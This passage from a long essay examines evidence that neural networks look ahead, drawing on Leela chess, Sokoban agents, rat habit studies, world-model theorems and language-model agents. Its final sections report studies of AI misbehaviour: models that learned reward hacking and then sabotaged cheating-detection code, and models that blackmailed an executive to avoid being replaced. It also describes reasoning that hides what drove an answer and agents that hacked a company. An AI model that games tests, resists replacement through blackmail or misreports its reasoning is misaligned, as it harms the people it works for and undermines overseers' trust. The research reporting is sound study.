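A network could look ahead without searching, by following one promising line and falling back on a usually safe move if that line turned out badly. Jenner and colleagues tested only for look-ahead along a single line. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

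Cruz looked for this in 609 positions where two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of about 50%. Call the lines that begin with these moves A and B. Patching the follow-up square in line B often made the network more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. The network's choice therefore depends on later moves in both lines.

This is a fairly weak comparison. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's probability automatically raises A's. The result doesn't show that the network can abandon a failed line and look for a new one. The lines are also short. Even at the seventh half-move, a probe identified the player's move more often than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was low.

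Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer and stronger Leela network. They broke its calculations into small components and identified the 100 that most influenced each of the two leading moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, with 1.6% overlap when the network scored one move clearly higher and 8.4% when the scores were close. Lin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some of the separation probably comes from the network's design, which scores each move from its own pair of squares. A network could also calculate moves separately without following each one to its consequences.

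One of their positions shows how far this can be from an ordinary search. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a White pawn from g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the initial low probability to the weight the network gave to defence. A program that tried the move on an internal board would find the mate with or without the pawn.

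There is good evidence that Leela looks a few moves ahead, and some evidence that it follows more than one line. That is a very small search compared with the 800 simulations per move AlphaZero ran in training. People who reject the run-time claim because they think danger requires extensive exploration of alternatives would need stronger evidence than this to explain away the chess networks.

### Solutions lost in the final layers

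Even when a network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and studied what happens between the middle of its calculation and its final output. They adapted the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers to show what move the network would choose if its calculation ended early.

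The last layer usually helps a great deal. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, the network was rated 2268 with it and 1670 without it. But in some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first and the final output didn't. Using the same selection method as Jenner and colleagues, they assembled 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network would play the rest of the solution after the correct first move was made.

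Both groups showed signs of look-ahead. Patching the follow-up square had a large effect in the forgotten puzzles too, and the same attention link mattered. Probes found the follow-up move in 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. In some forgotten puzzles, patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting that attention link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead was helping to find the solutions.

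About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network most often played a quiet move instead. In its later layers, the network gives more weight to protecting its own king and limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution was responsible, the researchers adjusted the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

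Leela does not seem to have copied these mistakes from the searches it learned to match. To check whether those searches also favored the cautious moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was also its most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

These positions probably never came up in training, so the network never received those answers. It acquired habits that work well in most positions, along with some ability to look ahead. In these positions, the teacher's search and the network's own look-ahead both find the right move, but the network still plays something else. This is a problem for the view that a policy's foresight is a copy of its teacher's. It also means that finding look-ahead inside a system doesn't show that look-ahead controls what the system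 does. A dangerous system might predict the consequences of its actions even if much of its behaviour comes from habits it learned in training.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* provides related evidence from a stronger Leela network. When that network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. About 2,000 steps of self-play training without tree search raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9%. Almost all the improvement came from near misses, and the training recovered no solutions that the network had originally given a probability below about 5%. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved further at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points in playing strength. The cautious play that makes the network fail some puzzles therefore probably helps it in ordinary games.

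### Planning in Sokoban without a supplied model

Leela learned from a teacher that searched, so its look-ahead might exist only because the training data contained the results of that search. Researchers can test this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards, without a search program, a teacher or a supplied predictive model. Its network runs through three layers three times for every move and keeps a memory between moves, so it has more chances to revise a plan than Leela has in a single pass.

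The researchers trained probes to read from each square's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the probes' readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent first formed a short, impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, its internal routes steadily came to match its later actions more closely.

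The researchers then changed the plans directly. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the agent would represent itself as never using the short route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. They also found evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man.

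Other research on this kind of network has found similar behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent's plan improves with more computation, and that the agent learns to pace around before committing itself, apparently to gain time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. The weights between them extend each route one square at a time, and so encode where a push would leave the box. That is part of a predictive model, although nobody gave the network one. Three further details make this look like a search among alternatives:

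- An obstacle puts a negative value at the end of a route. The value spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to develop.
- If two routes require different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.
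- Wiping what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also got the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, to solve a level on a 40×40 board by making the weights that extend its routes 1.4 times as strong. This partly meets p.b.'s requirement that an algorithm should work on unfamiliar inputs, although the agent needed the researchers' help.

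They conclude that the agent is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The values it plans by don't quite match the rewards used in training. The agent received a small penalty for each move, but the values in its path channels don't depend on a route's length. It still usually picks short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a system can plan competently by a standard slightly different from the one its developers set. Jenner writes in the post on Leela that the network is quite unlikely to contain a separate goal that someone could swap for another.

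Teams of AI research agents have partly replicated the Sokoban results. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the teams a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned, without giving them the earlier results or web access. On average, the teams' reports recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from the original study, which Chung co-authored. The teams missed the finding that the agent plans from both ends at once, and were less successful at changing its plans than at detecting them. The original paper may have been in the AI models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered no more than about 19% of the findings, so memory probably isn't the main explanation.

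### What still counts as acting without prediction

The Sokoban agent shows that a policy can predict consequences without a search program around it. It also complicates the whole-history claim, because training that starts without prediction may later come to include it. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plans began to form early in training. From then on, its predictions influenced which moves it made, and therefore which experiences it learned from.

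The same could be true of DeepNash and the Generals.io agent, which both learned without an explicit predictive model. We can't tell from their training method whether the finished networks plan internally. Researchers would have to look inside them, as they did with the Sokoban agent.

None of this refutes the run-time claim, which needs only one good example, and endgame tables still provide one. Strong neural networks are now less certain examples, and how much less certain depends on how much of their strength comes from look-ahead. Researchers could test this by disabling the look-ahead mechanisms in a network like Leela for entire games, without damaging its other abilities, and measuring how well it still played.

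## What happens when the goal or the rules change

As long as a game stays the same, a policy that stores the results of old predictions can play just as well as a program that makes new ones before every move. The two behave differently when the goal or the rules change. Suppose two people playing noughts and crosses agree that whoever completes a line now loses. A program that searches the whole game needs only a new score for finished boards, and will then play the new version perfectly. A program that follows a table made for the old game will keep completing lines. It will do so whether exhaustive search filled the table or a learner built it up from games against people, because the entries are the same.

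Changing the goal or the rules is therefore a practical test of how much foresight a policy still has. A system's response to change also affects how dangerous it is, because people who discover that it is doing harm will try to change its circumstances, for example by cancelling its passwords.

### The rat and the lever

Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until these rats ate far fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two. Finally, the researchers let all the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

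Withholding the pellets stopped the rats from learning anything new about what the lever produced. The rats with the aversion pressed less, which required them to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that pellets are now unpleasant.

This procedure is called outcome devaluation, and its result depends on practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after the change if they had earned 100 pellets by pressing, but rats that had earned 500 kept working for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it doesn't.

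Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, argued that theories of learning from reward gave an incomplete picture of how animals control their actions, though they had explained much about dopamine in the brain. Their *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, from the same year, proposed that two systems compete for control. One learns what each action leads to and searches through a tree of possible consequences. The other keeps a cache of values, one for each action. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains that the cache doesn't record which state an action would lead to, so it takes little computation to use but is slow to adapt.

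Suppose the value of a pellet falls from 1 to −1. The tree system follows the lever to the pellet, finds the new value and stops pressing. The cache still has a value of 1 for the lever, and only further presses can change it. If each unpleasant pellet moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards −1, the first lowers it to 0.8 and the seventh brings it below zero.

An animal might rely on a cache because the tree system also makes errors. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, the tree system's errors come from the difficulty of the calculation, while the cache's come from slow learning. If the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain, the tree system will control behavior in an unfamiliar task. With practice, the cache becomes more accurate while the calculation stays as hard as before, so the cache takes over. This would explain why 500 rewarded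 presses produced a habit and 100 did not.

The review also raises the possibility that the planning system trains the cache by giving it examples. That would be displaced foresight within a single brain. But the rat would still have its planning system after the change and could use it again, whereas a search-free chess policy no longer has the search that trained it.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

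Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar distinction in discussing AI safety. A direct optimiser works out its response when a situation arises. In situation s, it looks for the action a with the highest score U(s, a). An amortised optimiser learns from a dataset of situations sᵢ and good responses aᵢ. Training chooses the parameters φ of a network f to minimise the total error,

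Σ L(aᵢ, f_φ(sᵢ)),

where L measures how far the network's response is from the good one. When a new situation arises, the system simply responds with f_φ(s).

Millidge argues that amortised systems are probably much safer. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find a response unlike any it has given before. An amortised system can depart from its training data only as far as its network generalises, which is limited in current networks. Extra computing power makes an amortised system fit its data more closely. If the data contain little harmful behaviour, a closer fit should make such behaviour rarer, so the main remaining danger is that the network generalises wrongly. Millidge also expects amortised systems to show fewer sudden jumps in ability, and thinks developers could make them safer through their choice of data. But Millidge thinks advanced AI will most likely combine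 both kinds of optimisation.

One reader replied that this treats the dataset as fixed. In reinforcement learning, developers with more computing power would mostly use it to generate more experience. If a wide search produces the data, the dataset can include the dangerous strategies that a direct optimiser would find, and the network will learn them. Removing them could be as hard as controlling the search itself.

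This objection seems right for systems trained like AlphaZero, where Millidge's limit still existed but kept moving because the training data improved along with the network. Millidge's argument is more convincing for a network trained on fixed labels, such as the ChessBench network, whose labels left out the distance to checkmate.

Other readers questioned the claim that amortised systems would be predictable. Researchers can measure how a network's performance improves with scale on familiar kinds of data, but nobody can list every unfamiliar situation it might encounter. Millidge also thought it would be hard for networks with a fixed number of steps and no loops to carry out a powerful search internally. One reader was less sure, and Leela's look-ahead partly supports that doubt, although it is far less than a powerful search.

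Millidge pointed out in the same discussion that planning on the spot has weaknesses too. Small errors in a long prediction quickly add up, so practical systems usually plan again at every step, using what has just happened. Feedback can also help a system that doesn't plan, such as a thermostat, as long as its actions still have their usual effects.

### Two planning styles on changing tasks

Alver and Precup tested how a change of task affects decision-time planning and background planning. In their simplest experiment, an agent had to reach a goal square in a small grid, and the goal moved after 25 episodes. Both planners started with very inaccurate models and had to learn from experience. The background planner computed the best policy according to its model, while the decision-time planner only improved a fixed policy by one step.

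The decision-time planner did better at first, but the background planner overtook it as the models improved, and this happened again after the goal moved. Thorough planning lowers performance more when the model is bad and raises it more when the model is good, so the result in this case depended on how much each agent planned as well as when.

The results were different with neural networks and more complicated grids, some of which contained lava. Alver and Precup trained the agents on one set of tasks and then moved them to others. The background planner adapted more slowly because it kept learning from simulated experience of the old tasks, which its model was still producing. In another experiment, the agents had to attempt new tasks without any practice. The decision-time planner did significantly better at every level of difficulty because it could improve on its learned policy when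 it met the new task. Alver and Precup had predicted this, provided the planner's model could correctly simulate at least a few steps of the new task.

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) also found that a form of decision-time planning improved performance outside the training tasks. But most planning agents that generated their own intermediate targets accepted all of them, including impossible ones, and behaved erratically while trying to reach them. Performance improved significantly when Zhao trained an evaluator to reject impossible targets.

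A planner therefore adapts more easily to a new goal than to new rules. When the pellets became unpleasant, the rats' knowledge that the lever produced them was still correct. If the lever had started producing something else, their predictions would have been wrong, and they would have had to relearn what it did before they could plan with it.

### Chess networks on unfamiliar boards

AlphaZero's training method works for several games, but each trained network works for only one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Repeating the search and training under new rules can produce a new player, but the old policy can't produce one on its own.

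Smaller changes reveal more about what a network has learned. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves in ChessBench. Before training, they removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, allowing it to choose illegal moves.

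| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

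The network usually made legal moves on boards unlike any in its training, which a table of stored positions couldn't do. But on the boards crowded with knights, it rarely made good ones. The low agreement on shuffled starting positions is less serious, since many opening moves are about equally good.

Whole games give a better idea of how much an unfamiliar start can hurt the network's play. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished 115 Elo points above the middle version in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the same rules of movement. Against opponents on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that the shuffled start also hurts people, because they too depend on familiar patterns and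 memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

They also tried a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network chose legal moves about 96% of the time but finished last in the tournament, and its Lichess rating fell to 1178. It did better as Black than as White, perhaps because capturing pieces also helps in ordinary chess. Horde changes both the pieces and Black's goal, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

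The network couldn't take the new goal into account because its input described only the position. Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde either, since it searches for checkmate and Black has no king to attack. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. Search adapts quickly only after someone has given it the new rules and goal.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on three sets of 500 chess positions: positions common in master games, positions reached by playing ten random moves for each side, and positions with pieces scattered at random across the board. With little reasoning allowed, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the common positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Anthropic's Claude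 Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%, although nearly half of its answers counted as illegal across the three sets were moves that the checking program couldn't read.

The rules for moving pieces were identical in all three sets, so a model that had fully learned them should not have broken them more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard the increase in illegal moves as stronger evidence of a failure to generalise than the decline in move quality, since scattered positions may simply be harder to play. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss per move by 77% in the common positions and 65% in the scattered ones, where it still lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so later ones may do better.

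Leela, searching for two seconds per move, made no illegal moves and played far better than the language models. That isn't evidence that Leela has learned the rules better, because its network assigns probabilities only to legal moves, as Sandmann and colleagues explain. The program around the network determines which moves are legal.

The range of training positions may also matter. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained several small language models to give the best move in a chess position. One learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and found the right move in 82% of new checkmate positions. Another learned from fewer than 55,000 positions, taken from games that Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself, and was right only 2% of the time. Only 28% of its answers were legal moves, so it probably failed mainly because it had too little data.

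Tang's other experiment suggests an easier way to deal with new rules. RedPajama, a general language model with no special chess training, produced a legal move in 51% of positions when allowed ten attempts. The figure rose to 95% when a checking program gave the reason for rejecting each move. If the rules changed, developers would have to write a new checker but could avoid retraining the model.

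### Agents that can pursue many goals

These experiments concern particular systems, but a theorem in *General agents contain world models* applies however developers trained the agent. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that sufficiently versatile agents must have learned a predictive model. They study agents that receive a goal and then choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

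The agent can be imperfect, but if its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best agent would achieve 50% of the time.

The proof uses the agent's choices to work out what the agent knows. For example, someone could ask a robot to push a stiff door 50 times and give it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm first and succeed if the door opens at most 20 times, or raise its right arm first and succeed if the door opens more than 20 times. A competent robot will choose the more likely alternative. An outsider can repeat the request with other numbers in place of 20 to find where the robot switches arms. If it switches at about 25, the door probably opens on about half of all pushes.

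Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If the agent can achieve goals up to depth n, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.2 and a depth of 51, this gives

√[(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (50 × 0.8)] = √0.0125 ≈ 0.112.

The estimate therefore lies between about 0.39 and 0.61. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.8 has the same error limit if it can pursue goals of depth 201.

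The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the limit in the first example is 0.022, so the recovered model could assign the event a probability of zero. A broadly competent agent might therefore not know that an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences.

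This result limits what developers can achieve by keeping search and simulators out of training. If trial and error produced an agent this general, its policy would still contain a predictive model. For such an agent, the whole-history claim can at most mean that nobody supplied it with predictions during training, since it must have learned the information needed to make them.

### Which agents the theorem leaves out

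The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how large the transition probabilities are. Its choice can show that one action is more likely to work than another, but it would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. With longer goals, the agent must weigh repeated successes against repeated failures, so its choices depend on the actual probabilities.

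A search-free chess policy isn't short-sighted in this sense, because the result it was trained to achieve can be dozens of moves away, even if it calculates only one move at a time. It falls outside the theorem because it has only one goal, and chess also breaks two of the theorem's other assumptions. Players can't return to earlier positions after a capture or a pawn move, and the probability of each reply changes with the opponent. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a strong chess policy contains a predictive model, though experiments on a particular network can find signs of one.

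Richens and colleagues also note that an agent might not use the model in its policy to plan. A table listing a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though the agent would only be looking up answers. A very general agent could therefore still fit the run-time claim in principle. Someone else could still extract the model from the policy, and the researchers suggest using it to check whether an agent's plans are safe.

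Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same one. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. An agent can use that fact to pursue many goals without knowing whether the light triggers the siren or the siren triggers the light. But if someone unplugs the light, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the siren will still sound. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment.

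### Random choices and hidden information

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the new result requires a failure rate below one half, because the test offers two alternatives and an agent could otherwise pass by tossing a coin.

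The guarantee for these agents is also looser. With a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.2 and a depth of 51, the error can be as large as 0.206, compared with 0.112 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also shows that the theorem applies to agents that can handle a much smaller range of goals than the original proof required, as long as they don't act at random. Two alternatives per goal are enough. For example, a robot might have to choose between opening the stiff door on a single push and failing to open it on five pushes in a row. If it always picks the likelier alternative and chooses the single push, the chance p that a push opens the door must be at least (1 − p)⁵, so p is at least about 24.5%. Comparing other numbers of successes and failures narrows the range further.

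The extension to hidden information is weaker than it sounds. It measures success by the true state of the world, even if the agent can't see that state, so an agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent also has unlimited time, so after its first choice it can do as well as possible on the goals used in the proof by moving at random until it reaches the right states. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less. The result does not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to an agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

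## Where language-model agents get their foresight

Most of the current worry about dangerous AI concerns language-model agents, not game players. These agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Agents have more varied training than chess networks, which get their foresight from a teacher's search or from self-play. Agents can also write out their reasoning between actions.

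### Weak or hazardous

LeCun thinks language-model agents have no foresight. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) divides agents into two kinds. One kind maps a state to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he puts language-model agents in this group. The other uses a world model to predict what its actions would do, and searches for actions that accomplish the task. AMI Labs, the company he chairs, is building the second kind.

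LeCun's design also uses prediction for safety. The system checks each predicted outcome against its task and against "guardrail objectives", which are conditions the outcome has to meet, so the guardrails can't work without predictions. For example, a robot carrying boiling water could reject a route because it predicts a collision with a child.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun nevertheless isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally relaxed about a series of incidents that included OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He thinks the agents did what people asked, and he blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him telling an audience in Seoul that current AI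 isn't smart enough to control humanity.

LeCun therefore argues that because agents lack foresight, they are both too weak to take over and hazardous to use. These conclusions are compatible, since an agent that can't seize a country can still kill someone by accident. If agents do predict consequences, they might have fewer accidents, but they would also be better able to cause harm by planning it, and LeCun's reason for thinking they can't take over would no longer hold.

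LeCun's own remarks allow for exceptions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a "pure" language model does no search, but he accepts that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He also notes that developers can run programs and check proofs during training. In Seoul he exempted mathematics and software from his claim that AI mostly replays what people already know. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, which suggests one place where foresight could enter.

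### Text by people who planned

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of human writing. Much of that writing records somebody's foresight. For example, recipe writers tell cooks to heat the oven before mixing the batter, and programmers leave notes warning that a change will break something else. AlphaGo's first network also learned from people who had looked ahead, but it was trained only on their moves. Written text often includes the writer's reasoning too, which is missing from the visit counts used to train AlphaZero.

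In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether such text affects how well a model learns to plan. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 3, 4, 25 and 30 to make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small language models with the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen reached about 60% accuracy while Llama reached about 30%.

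The researchers traced the gap to habits that Qwen already had before this training: checking its work, abandoning failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama caught up when they first showed it examples of these habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. It also caught up after extra training on mathematical web text selected for the same habits. So text can supply a way of looking ahead, which rewards then strengthen. However, this was a small experiment with one arithmetic puzzle.

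Models can also learn look-ahead that their training text doesn't spell out. A published poem, for example, shows the finished lines but not the poet's search for a rhyme. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began a line ending in "rabbit", its activations already represented that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also tried to impose a new final word in 25 poems and succeeded in about 70% of cases.

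This resembles the look-ahead in Leela, but the model was anticipating its own next line. Predicting how a stranger will respond to an email is harder, and the poems don't show whether the model can do it.

### Outcomes checked in software

Developers also train agents by trial and error on tasks that software can check. They give the agent a programming problem in a sandbox, let it edit files and run commands, and reward it if the finished program passes a set of tests. DeepSWE, which the Agentica project and Together AI released in 2025, trained on about 4,500 such problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Over 200 training steps, its success rate on a separate set of real programming problems rose from 23% to 42%. Newer agents do much better, but DeepSWE is a useful example because its developers published the method. They also noticed that the agent had started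 considering unusual inputs and checking that its changes hadn't broken existing features.

The test result at the end of an attempt affects the credit given to every action before it, so an early choice can be reinforced or discouraged because of something that happens dozens of steps later. As with self-play, whether this counts as prediction is debatable. Either way, people wrote many of the tests after thinking about how a program might go wrong, so the reward reflects some of their foresight.

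Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes this training in a way that comes close to the objection. He had long argued that language models can't plan reliably alone and should propose plans for a separate verifier to check. He says reinforcement learning on checked answers compiles the verifier's signal into the model. During training, the model generates many attempts, the verifier marks them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that passed. Later it produces such answers without the verifier.

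Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 16. With 16 independent attempts and a perfect verifier, the chance of finding at least one solution is 1 − (15/16)^16, or about 64%. If training raises the success rate of a single attempt to 64%, the model succeeds as often in one attempt as it previously did with 16 attempts and a verifier. Unlike AlphaZero's search, the verifier doesn't have to look ahead for this to work.

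Kambhampati's account implies that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Yue and colleagues supported this in 2025 when they found that models trained on checked answers beat their original versions with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems than the originals when each had hundreds of attempts. Similarly, self-play mostly helped the chess network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* with problems it had already come close to solving. But also in 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The size of the effect probably depends on how long the training lasts and how often the model finds something new by chance.

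Verifiers can also reward behavior nobody wanted. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned about the tricks from the documents, and the rewards made it use them habitually. Its misbehavior then spread beyond what had been rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, although sabotage had never been rewarded.

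Some developers train language models to predict consequences directly. In 2025 the Meta laboratory that LeCun founded released Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. It was trained partly on records of running programs, from which it learned how each line changes the program's variables. It also learned from records of agents' actions and the computer's responses. It is a predictive model in LeCun's sense, though only for computers.

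### Reasoning copied from another model

A model can also learn from reasoning that another model has written. This is distillation again, and it is the closest parallel to ChessBench among language models. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model, which had learned to reason largely from checked answers, to produce about 800,000 worked examples for training smaller models. One of those models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with a long course of reinforcement learning.

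DeepSeek trained R1 partly on reasoning generated by an earlier version of the model, keeping the examples whose answers passed the checks. This is close to expert iteration, but uses sampling and checking instead of tree search. A model trained this way may never have tried a task that the earlier model learned by trial and error, but its skill still depends on those trials.

Training a model to copy reasoning doesn't always give it foresight, though. Stechly, Kambhampati and others trained small models to find paths through mazes by imitating records of A*, a standard search algorithm. Each record listed the search steps, followed by the path. They trained other models on records whose search steps came from a different maze, and so were no help in solving the one at hand. These models did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

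The correct paths in those examples still came from search, so the models did learn from its results, but they apparently didn't need a true account of how the search had found them. A model that has learned to write in the style of deliberation may therefore have learned less about consequences than its text suggests. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models solving ordinary problems, because their reasoning is harder to check line by line than a maze search.

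### Reasoning written while acting

When an agent writes that deleting a file will break a program, and then leaves the file alone, it has predicted a consequence while acting. We don't need to explain this foresight as something inherited from training. Such reasoning can help, as it did for GPT-5 in chess tests by Pleiss and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues first described WebDreamer, a web agent, in late 2024. Before clicking anything, it prompts a language model to describe what would happen after each candidate action, then compares the descriptions. This follows LeCun's recommendation to imagine the effects of actions before choosing one. This method raised the agent's success rate on one set of web tasks from about 18% to about 24%. Exploring the real pages by tree search did slightly better, but an agent can't always undo a purchase or a message on a real site.

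The same ability can serve a harmful aim. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. The models read in the messages that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In their written reasoning, models often considered what the executive would do if threatened, and chose blackmail because they expected it to prevent their replacement. The researchers designed the test to leave few other options, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The reasoning still counts against the idea that language-model agents can't represent what their actions would achieve.

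Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what determined an action. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in exam questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later that year that the value of this evidence depends on how hard the task is. If a model could have answered without writing anything, its text may be a justification that played no part in producing the answer. When the task is too hard for that, the model has to do some of the necessary calculation in the text.

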